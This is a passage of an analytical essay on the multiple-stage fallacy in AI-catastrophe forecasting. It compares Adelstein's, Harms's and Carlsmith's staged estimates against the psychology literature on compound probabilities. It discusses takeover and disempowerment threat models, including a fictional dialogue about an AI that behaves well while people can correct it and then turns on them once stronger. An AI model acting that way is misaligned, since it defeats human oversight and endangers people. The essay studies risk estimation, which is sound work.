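The forecast has about sixteen years left, but there is already evidence about some of its steps. A 2026 essay, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here’s Why*, describes a massive increase in the quality of AI agents over the previous year and AI breakthroughs in mathematics and computer science. Its author expects AGI by 2040. This evidence is a good reason to raise the 60% for the first step, but even 100% would raise the total to only 0.67%. The low forecast depends much more on the second, third and fifth steps. For tasks that AI does well, people can already compare the price of its work with $25 an hour, but the third step is about nearly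 all tasks.

Regulation has begun to develop as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected. In June 2026, according to the same essay, the US government temporarily restricted access to two of Anthropic's models for fear of cyberattacks. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the government to help pace progress. Governments seem to react as AI gets stronger, although a temporary restriction is not a derailment.

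### Bentham's Bulldog and the five stages

Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, wrote *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* in response to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The book argues that everyone will die if anyone uses anything like present methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Adelstein listed five things that could prevent this and estimated the probability of each, assuming the others had failed.

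| What could prevent catastrophe | Chance that it does | Chance of catastrophe still being possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| 2. Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| 3. Better alignment methods work | 70% | 8.1% |
| 4. A near miss frightens people into shutting AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| 5. The AI is unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 2.6% |

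He thought even 2.6% was an appallingly high risk. He also estimated about an 8% chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways, such as through human misuse.

Adelstein expected the accusation and answered it in a footnote. He said his numbers were explicitly conditional, and that someone could reach his fourth stage and still reasonably doubt that everyone would die. He said Trump's case was different because a candidate who had survived three stages would very likely survive the rest. He added that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply.

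Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, argued in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* (2026) that telling yourself your probabilities are conditional doesn't prevent the fallacy. He accused Adelstein of making all three errors on Yudkowsky's list.

Harms's best example of weak updating is the third stage, which assumes that ordinary training has already failed. Several of Adelstein's reasons for optimism at this stage are more ordinary training, such as rewarding good behaviour and putting the AI in many different environments. Harms was right to call this double counting, because whatever made these methods fail at the second stage would probably make them fail again. Adelstein's list also includes some newer ideas, such as lie detectors for AI and having AI do alignment research, so the 70% should fall, but not to zero.

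If better methods have a 40% chance of working after ordinary training fails, rather than 70%, the total doubles to 5.2%. In the worst case, they never work, so the third stage drops out and the total is 8.6%. Harms suggested merging the two stages into one with a 91% chance of success. This leaves the total unchanged, because the chance of failure is still 9% (0.3 × 0.3), but it makes Adelstein's confidence that someone will solve alignment more obvious.

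Part of Harms's criticism of the second stage was directed at reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes it towards the ones they prefer. A commenter pointed out that Adelstein used the term loosely for the whole range of ordinary alignment methods, and Harms conceded the point after checking with Adelstein. But that broader meaning makes the double counting worse, because the more methods the second stage covers, the fewer are left to try at the third.

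Harms also thought 60% was far too high for the fourth stage. He argued that an AI would have to do something frightening, and people would have to notice, unite against it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. He quoted Adelstein's own remark that five things with an 80% chance each will all happen only about a third of the time. Here Harms used the method he objected to. People who notice the danger and unite are more likely to win, so five flat 80% guesses are no better conditioned on earlier steps than the estimates he criticises.

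A lower number may be right for other reasons. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* reports that a series of alarming but limited AI incidents had drawn much more attention from companies and officials, yet it gives only a 30% chance that people would catch and stop a rogue AI in time. Using 30% for Adelstein's fourth stage raises his total to 4.5%. Also using 40% for the third stage raises it to 9%.

The disjunctive routes to catastrophe that Harms listed were human misuse, a gradual loss of influence to AI, and a single rogue AI in a world where most AIs are safe. Harms acknowledged that Adelstein had counted misuse separately, in his 8%. The single rogue AI is a better objection, because Adelstein had agreed to a paraphrase of his second stage in which the large majority of AIs end up aligned, and one exception might be enough for a catastrophe. Harms gave no probability for this route, so he showed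 that it was missing but not that it mattered much. Adelstein had also considered adding a number for ways to survive that he hadn't thought of, but left it out.

The charge of middling guesses concerns Adelstein's remark that taking "the outside view" on each step (judging it without relying on the detailed arguments) still gives a low total. Harms replied that if someone gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving AI in each of the next hundred years, the total chance of doom is 63%, even though 99% sounds safe and modest for a single year such as 2093. This is a fair criticism of the remark. Adelstein himself noted that 50% on each of his five steps gives 3.1%, very close to his own answer. But his actual numbers vary a good deal, and he argued for each of them.

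Harms preferred two stages: we might not build superintelligence, and if we do, it might turn out fine. Adelstein would then have to say that superintelligence, once built, has a 97% chance of not ending in catastrophe. He might find that harder to believe than the five separate numbers, though he wouldn't know from this alone which number to revise.

The main disagreement is over the second stage. Adelstein understood Yudkowsky and Soares to think that ordinary training has almost no chance of working. Replacing his 70% with zero, and keeping the two lower numbers for the third and fourth stages, gives about 30%. Any adjustment for correlation alone has a much smaller effect.

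### Adelstein's answers

Harms reported several of Adelstein's private replies. Adelstein explained that his 10% probability of never building superintelligence covered the very distant future, not just this century. He conceded that existing models had seemed safe more because they weren't very agentic than because they were nice. He did not change his position on the fifth stage, saying it was not certain that an AI with human helpers and some robots could destroy the world.

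He also defended the estimate in a February 2026 debate with Liron Shapira, who hosts a show about AI risk and puts the chance of doom at 50%. In the notes to Doom Debates' *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%* (2026), Shapira wrote that Adelstein's case had not convinced him. But in a comment on Harms's post, Shapira admitted that he had warned Adelstein about the fallacy but had not pinned down what was wrong with the stages, something Harms had done for the third stage.

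Shapira also supplied a longer list that leads to a much higher number. He had collected eleven claims that would each let someone reject the case for doom, such as that AI won't be a physical threat or that intelligence brings moral goodness. Doom requires all eleven to fail. The author of *My P(doom) is 17.42%* went through them and got 42%, which works out at an average of about 92% per step. Adelstein's five steps average 48%. (The 17.42% in the title comes from giving 60% weight to the much lower estimates of superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. It has nothing to do with the number of steps.)

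### Multiplying towards doom

Soares deliberately multiplied the chances of things that must all go right in his account of survival. In a fictional dialogue, the characters Simplicia and Doomimir discuss whether the standard case for doom unintentionally does the same.

Doomimir argues that an AI may behave well while it is weaker than humans and people can still correct it, then turn on them once it is stronger. Suppose two dozen things change between those two periods. Even if researchers anticipate most of them, some of their solutions will fail on the first try, when they need to work.

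Simplicia asks whether the list of 24 problems is an example of the multiple-stage fallacy. If each problem has a 95% chance of going well and they are independent, the chance that all of them do is only 29%. For an overall chance of 90%, each would need about 99.6%, which sounds absurdly confident. She suspects that the problems are related and that the list makes survival look harder than it is.

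Suppose, for example, that there is a 90% chance that an AI's good behaviour carries over fully to the new situation, so that all 24 problems go well, and a 10% chance that it doesn't carry over at all, so that none do. Each problem then has a 90% chance of going well. Multiplying these chances as if the problems were independent gives an 8% chance that all 24 go well, when the correct figure is 90%.

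Simplicia's example is image generation, which works because learning one thing about images is not independent of learning the others. A sceptic could have said that an image generator must learn what hands look like, what birds look like, which colours go together, and so on, and that nobody could get all of this right in one go.

But developers didn't get it right on the first try. They could look at a malformed hand, change the training and try again as often as they liked. Doomimir's argument is about a situation where the first serious failure is fatal. The example supports the claim that a model can learn many things together, but it doesn't show that they will all work when there is no second try.

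Harms gives a reason to take the long list seriously, though he was writing about plans that an AI proposes for its own alignment. He compares alignment to computer security, where checking 90% of a program written by an untrustworthy contractor doesn't make your money 90% safe. If a strong AI is looking for a weak point, a single failure would ruin the result, although a common factor can still make it likely that all the parts hold.

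Simplicia alleges that Doomimir's argument relies on bad conditioning and on numbers that aren't extreme enough. Her arithmetic shows how these errors would distort his conclusion, but she doesn't show that his 24 problems share a cause. Doomimir never gives a probability for any of the problems, and he answers only that she has asked a stupid question.

One reader of the dialogue jokingly defined the "multiple stage fallacy fallacy" as the belief that the chain rule of probability is false. The reader thought the real mistakes were neglecting disjunctive routes and updating too little, both of which are on Yudkowsky's list. The reader also complained that people too often remember the fallacy's name but don't look for the mistake itself.

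The same reader explained what that work might look like for an AI company. If a team keeps discovering problems only after they occur, each repair is a reason to expect it to miss the next problem too, including one it can't survive. If it has a record of preventing problems, or if its systems don't produce any, there is somewhat more reason for hope. Simplicia and Doomimir could use such a record to estimate how strongly success on one problem predicts success on the next.

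## Evidence on whether splitting a forecast into steps improves it

Critics of Silver, Carlsmith and Adelstein say that multiplying the probabilities of successive stages produces estimates that are too low. Psychologists have studied parts of this question since the 1970s, and one of their oldest findings is that people overestimate the chance of several events all happening when they judge it without multiplying.

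In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), Maya Bar-Hillel let people choose between bets. One bet paid out if they drew a red marble from a bag that was half red. Another paid out if they drew red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. A clear majority preferred the second bet, although it had only a 48% chance of winning (0.9⁷). A third bet paid out for at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red. People preferred the first bet to this one, although this one had a 52% chance of winning. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman attributed both mistakes to anchoring, in which people start from the chance of a single draw and adjust it too little.

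Tversky and Kahneman thought this bias would make people too hopeful about plans, which need many things to go right, and too relaxed about complex systems such as nuclear reactors, which can fail in many ways. In forecasts about AI, the bias could inflate the probability of either takeover or survival, depending on which one the forecaster pictures as a chain of events. Someone who pictures survival that way, as Soares does, will tend to overrate its probability.

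The marble bets are also much easier than forecasts, because a forecaster has to estimate the probabilities as well as combine them. In the bets, people knew what was in the bags and the draws were independent, so the only hard part was combining the probabilities, which multiplication does exactly.

People's answers may be sensible outside the laboratory. A burglar who has a 90% chance of opening each of ten independent locks has a 35% chance of opening them all, and most people would probably guess higher. But anyone who watched a real burglar open nine locks would conclude that he was good at it and expect the tenth to open, which is how Yudkowsky wanted Silver to reason.

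### How the list changes the answer

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Fault Trees* (1978), showed people a diagram of reasons a car might not start. It had seven branches, six for particular kinds of trouble, such as the battery or the fuel system, and one for "all other problems". Experienced mechanics imagined 100 cars that wouldn't start and divided them among the branches. Other mechanics did the same with a diagram that left out three of the branches. They should have put all the cases from the missing branches under "all other problems", but that category grew by only half that amount. People who weren't mechanics did much worse. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested several explanations and found that a major one was that people don't think of the missing causes.

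Anyone who writes a list of stages and then asks what else could lead to the outcome is in the same position as the second group of mechanics. Carlsmith's extra percentage point or two for omitted routes could therefore be too low, and so could anyone's allowance for unlisted ways to survive.

Listing the possibilities has the opposite effect. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Koehler found that people gave a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes", although the two are the same. Stanford physicians made a similar mistake about a hypothetical emergency patient. People may have taken the longer description as a hint, so Tversky and Koehler tried a version without any hint. Each person estimated the percentage of couples whose number of children matched the last digit of that person's phone number. The average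 answers for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

They also found that describing the alternatives to an outcome in more detail makes the outcome seem less likely. Kaufman's thirty ways for cryonics to fail could have this effect on a reader even if nobody multiplies the probabilities. Somebody who wants a high number can instead list ways for the outcome to happen. If people won't assign less than 1% to any item, a list of a hundred independent routes produces a probability of at least 63%. People seldom do this calculation explicitly. More often they call the case for something "disjunctive" and leave the audience to assume that the probability is high.

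The same steps can raise or lower an estimate, depending on how they are presented. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, traced the conjunction fallacy to the way extra detail can make a scenario seem more typical. A vivid story of an AI takeover may seem more likely for this reason, whereas a table with a probability beside each event encourages readers to multiply the probabilities, which lowers the estimate.

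### Why guesses stay near the middle

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, give the best evidence for Yudkowsky's complaint about middling guesses. In five studies, people gave probabilities too close to an equal split among whatever possibilities the question listed. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start from an equal split and adjust too little. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it.

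For example, people asked whether Sunday will be the hottest day of next week tend to think of two possibilities, yes and no, which pulls their estimates towards 1/2. People asked which day will be the hottest tend to think of seven, which pulls their estimates towards 1/7. Fox and Rottenstreich reported this kind of effect in 2003, and Ding and Feldman repeated their experiments with 603 Americans. According to Espinosa (2025), in *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing*, most of the results held up but the effects were smaller. Seven of the eleven effects went in the original direction but were weaker, and two were indistinguishable from zero.

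Each stage in a chain is a yes-or-no question, and so is "Will AI cause an existential catastrophe?", so staged and direct estimates are both subject to a pull towards 50%. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a judged probability as a weighted mix of the person's evidence and an equal share for each possible outcome. Suppose, for illustration, that equal shares get 20% of the weight, and that the forecaster conditions correctly and leaves nothing out.

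| True chance of each of six stages | True chance of all six | Product of the six judged chances | Direct judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | 30% | 53% |
| 70% | 12% | 8% | 19% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 11% |
| 30% | 0.07% | 0.15% | 10% |

Multiplying stage probabilities works poorly when every stage is very likely, and estimating the final probability directly works poorly when the outcome is rare. People who disagree about AI risk also disagree about which case applies, so pessimists have good reason to distrust the multiplied estimate and optimists have equally good reason to distrust the direct one.

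Tversky and Kahneman describe another experiment, in which one group named values for 24 quantities, such as the distance from New Delhi to Peking, so that the odds would be 9 to 1 that the truth lay on a particular side. These judgments proved too bold. A second group saw the values and estimated the odds, giving a median answer of only 3 to 1. This group was too cautious, since events to which it gave an average probability of 34% happened 26% of the time. Errors of this size compound over a chain of stages. If six stages each have a 74% chance and a forecaster gives each 66%, the product is 8% instead of 16%.

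Some evidence also suggests that people update too little on earlier stages. Suppose an urn contains red and white balls, with twice as many of one colour as of the other. If 20 draws produce 12 red and 8 white, the odds are 16 to 1 that the urn is mostly red. Tversky and Kahneman report that people's odds in such problems are far less extreme than the correct ones. Those people had seen the evidence, while a forecaster has to imagine it, which is presumably harder. However, the same article describes people overreacting to a short personality sketch, so people don't always update too little.

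In *Partition–Edit–Count*, Fox and Levav found that people often judge a conditional probability by listing the possible cases, crossing out those that the new information rules out, and counting the rest. This method could mislead someone who splits a forecast into stages. Passing the first stage doesn't rule out either passing or failing the second, so someone who only counts cases will put the second stage near 50%, even if passing the first was very informative. Fox and Levav studied probability puzzles, so applying their finding to forecasts about AI is speculative.

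### Tests of accuracy

Some experiments have compared people's estimates with the right answers. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon randomly assigned 151 people to answer questions either directly or in parts. Those who answered in parts were more accurate, especially on subjects they knew little about. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) expected splitting to help only when a quantity was extreme and very uncertain. They reanalysed two earlier studies and found that it had helped on nine such problems but not on six others.

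These experiments were about quantities, so their results may not apply to the probability of an AI catastrophe, even though it might seem to qualify as extreme and uncertain. To estimate how many pianos there are in a city, one might multiply the number of households by the share that own a piano. If the first guess is too high and the second too low, the errors partly cancel. Errors in probabilities have less room to cancel, because no probability can exceed 100%. A forecaster can overstate a 95% stage by a factor of about 1.05 at most, but can understate it by much more. When all the stages are very likely, most of the large errors will therefore be understatements.

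According to the literature review *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, researchers have seldom compared split forecasts with those of a control group that forecast the whole. In one exception, Edmundson (1990) found that people extended a series of past figures more accurately when they estimated its trend, seasonal pattern and random variation separately. In another, Webby, O'Connor and Edmundson (2005) found that it helped to estimate the effects of several simultaneous events one at a time. Neither task involved multiplying the chances of successive events.

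The experiments in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* come closer. Graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions both directly and by way of a related event. To find the probability of A, one can pick a related event B and use

P(A) = P(B) × P(A|B) + P(not B) × P(A|not B)

The combined answers were more accurate than the direct ones, and more consistent when the students took the questionnaire again. This is apparently because combining several judgments evens out random errors.

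The students' method uses conditional probabilities, but unlike a chain of required stages, it also counts the chance that the outcome happens without the earlier event. Suppose event B has a 60% chance, and outcome A has a 50% chance with B and a 20% chance without it. The formula gives A a probability of 30% + 8% = 38%, while a chain that treated B as a required stage would give 30%. The method's success therefore doesn't support using a list of stages that leaves out such alternative routes.

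AI forecasters have begun to use chains as well. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, includes an example in which one justified a 7% forecast by the number of requirements that all had to be met. The post also reports a founder's statement that his company's AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. If that is true, the system is very good, but we can't tell from its profits whether the chains help. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning copies of an AI forecaster to answer directly, use four stages or use eight, on questions whose answers arrive within months. This would be much easier than with people, because each copy could start without having seen the others' numbers.

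### The superforecasters and Carlsmith's premises

Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, had a group of them review Carlsmith's report. They first worked alone, then challenged each other on a shared platform and made their final forecasts in May 2023. Carlsmith published the median forecasts in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023).

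| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| 4. More than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the numbers above | 5.1% | 0.2% |
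| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Their probabilities for these multiply to 42%, and his to 21%. Their low total comes mainly from the 5% they gave the fifth premise, which isn't a middling guess. Carlsmith regarded the sixth premise as largely a question of ethics and was less inclined to defer to the superforecasters on it. Using his 95% for that premise would raise their product from 0.2% to 0.5%.

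The forecasters' overall estimate was five times the product of their median estimates for each premise. Such a gap can appear even if every forecaster multiplies correctly, so it isn't necessarily evidence of the multiple-stage fallacy. Suppose three people consider two premises. The first gives 5% and 60%, the second gives 60% and 5%, and the third gives 5% and 5%. The median for each premise is 5%, so the product of the medians is 0.25%. Multiplying each person's own estimates gives 3%, 3% and 0.25%, so the median overall estimate is 3%.

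It would be better to compare each person's product with the same person's direct estimate. The survey included a question on whether the two differed significantly and in which direction, but Carlsmith doesn't summarise the answers in his post. His earlier reviewers' estimates are little help here. Nine reviewers gave numbers for all six premises, and for eight of them the overall estimate is about the same as the product, probably because they just multiplied. Only Kokotajlo's overall estimate was clearly different.

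When Good Judgment asked about the risk in another way, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if that happened, a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Together these imply a 2.4% risk, about twelve times the 0.2% from multiplying the six medians. Much of the difference could come from the extra 130 years. The definitions also differ, and the forecasters evidently saw AGI as a higher bar than APS systems, since they gave AGI a 40% chance and APS systems 80%. Still, the 0.2% alone gives a poor idea of how worried they were.

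### What forecasters can do about it

Yudkowsky advises against the method. Practising forecasters tend to defend it, at least for short chains. One of them, Gregory Lewis, defended it in the discussion of Carlsmith's report and said he thought the longest chain he had used had four steps.

An essay on the forum LessWrong agrees with Yudkowsky that the method gives low answers, but says people exaggerate the importance of disjunctive routes, because most AI catastrophes would involve most of Carlsmith's premises anyway. It attributes the low answers more to underestimated correlations. For example, a trader who loses money on three unrelated shares on three consecutive days should be warier of betting against the market on the fourth, even if he has no idea why he was wrong. Soares had made a similar point about predictions whose early stages come true.

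The essay supports this with a theorem about logical inductors, which are idealised reasoners that assign probabilities to mathematical statements. If a fairly simple procedure produces an endless series of statements consistent with the reasoner's axioms, the probability it assigns to the next statement, given all the previous ones, approaches 1. But this is a long-run result, so it doesn't establish what the probabilities should be over only six stages.

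The essay's other evidence is that reviewers who gave a high probability to one of Carlsmith's premises tended to give high probabilities to the others. Thirteen of the 15 correlations between pairs of premises were positive. The essay's author rightly puts almost no weight on this, because correlated opinions don't show that the events themselves are correlated. The author also hadn't seen good evidence that the method gives low answers in practice.

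One reader of the essay argued that splitting a forecast into stages leads to underestimates. The reader put the chance of not underestimating at 90% for the first stage, 80% for the second, and so on down to 50% for the sixth, which leaves only an 8% chance of avoiding an underestimate at all six. This argument multiplies six guesses, which is the method it criticizes. It also ignores the possibility that an overestimate at one stage makes up for an underestimate at another.

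For people who multiply stage probabilities, the simplest check is to write down a direct estimate of the final probability before multiplying. An estimate made afterward may just copy the product, as seems to have happened with Carlsmith's reviewers. If the direct estimate and the product differ, the forecaster should look for the stage whose probability they don't believe. The marble experiments are a good reason not to trust the direct estimate automatically.

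The work on support theory suggests splitting the opposite outcome too, since describing only one outcome in detail makes it seem more likely. This requires new guesses, because subtracting the old ones from 100%, as Carlsmith did, can't reveal an inconsistency. If a list of conditions for catastrophe gives 5% and a separate list of conditions for survival gives 60%, 35% is missing, and the forecaster has to work out which routes the lists omit or which guesses are too low.

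Naming common factors has the most direct experimental support, because the business students did something similar when they brought in a related event. Suppose someone had chosen Carlsmith's two 40% figures, for the third and fifth premises, without considering that both depend on how competently society responds. Suppose also that competent and incompetent responses are equally likely. The two figures might then be 20% and 15% if the response is competent, and 60% and 65% if it is not. Each figure still averages 40%, but the chance of both is 21% instead of 16%, and Carlsmith's total rises from 5.1% to 6.7%. A stronger common factor would raise it more.

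The fault-tree experiments support listing omitted routes to an outcome individually, since forecasters are likely to assign too little probability to a catch-all "other" category. Forecasters should list the ways the outcome could fail to happen just as thoroughly, or the longer list will introduce its own bias.

Redoing the estimate with more stages and with fewer is also worthwhile. Fox and Clemen's results give good reason to expect the answer to change, although they don't show which number of stages is best. If the total keeps falling as stages are added, the probabilities assigned to the stages are probably too low, because splitting a stage shouldn't change its overall probability.
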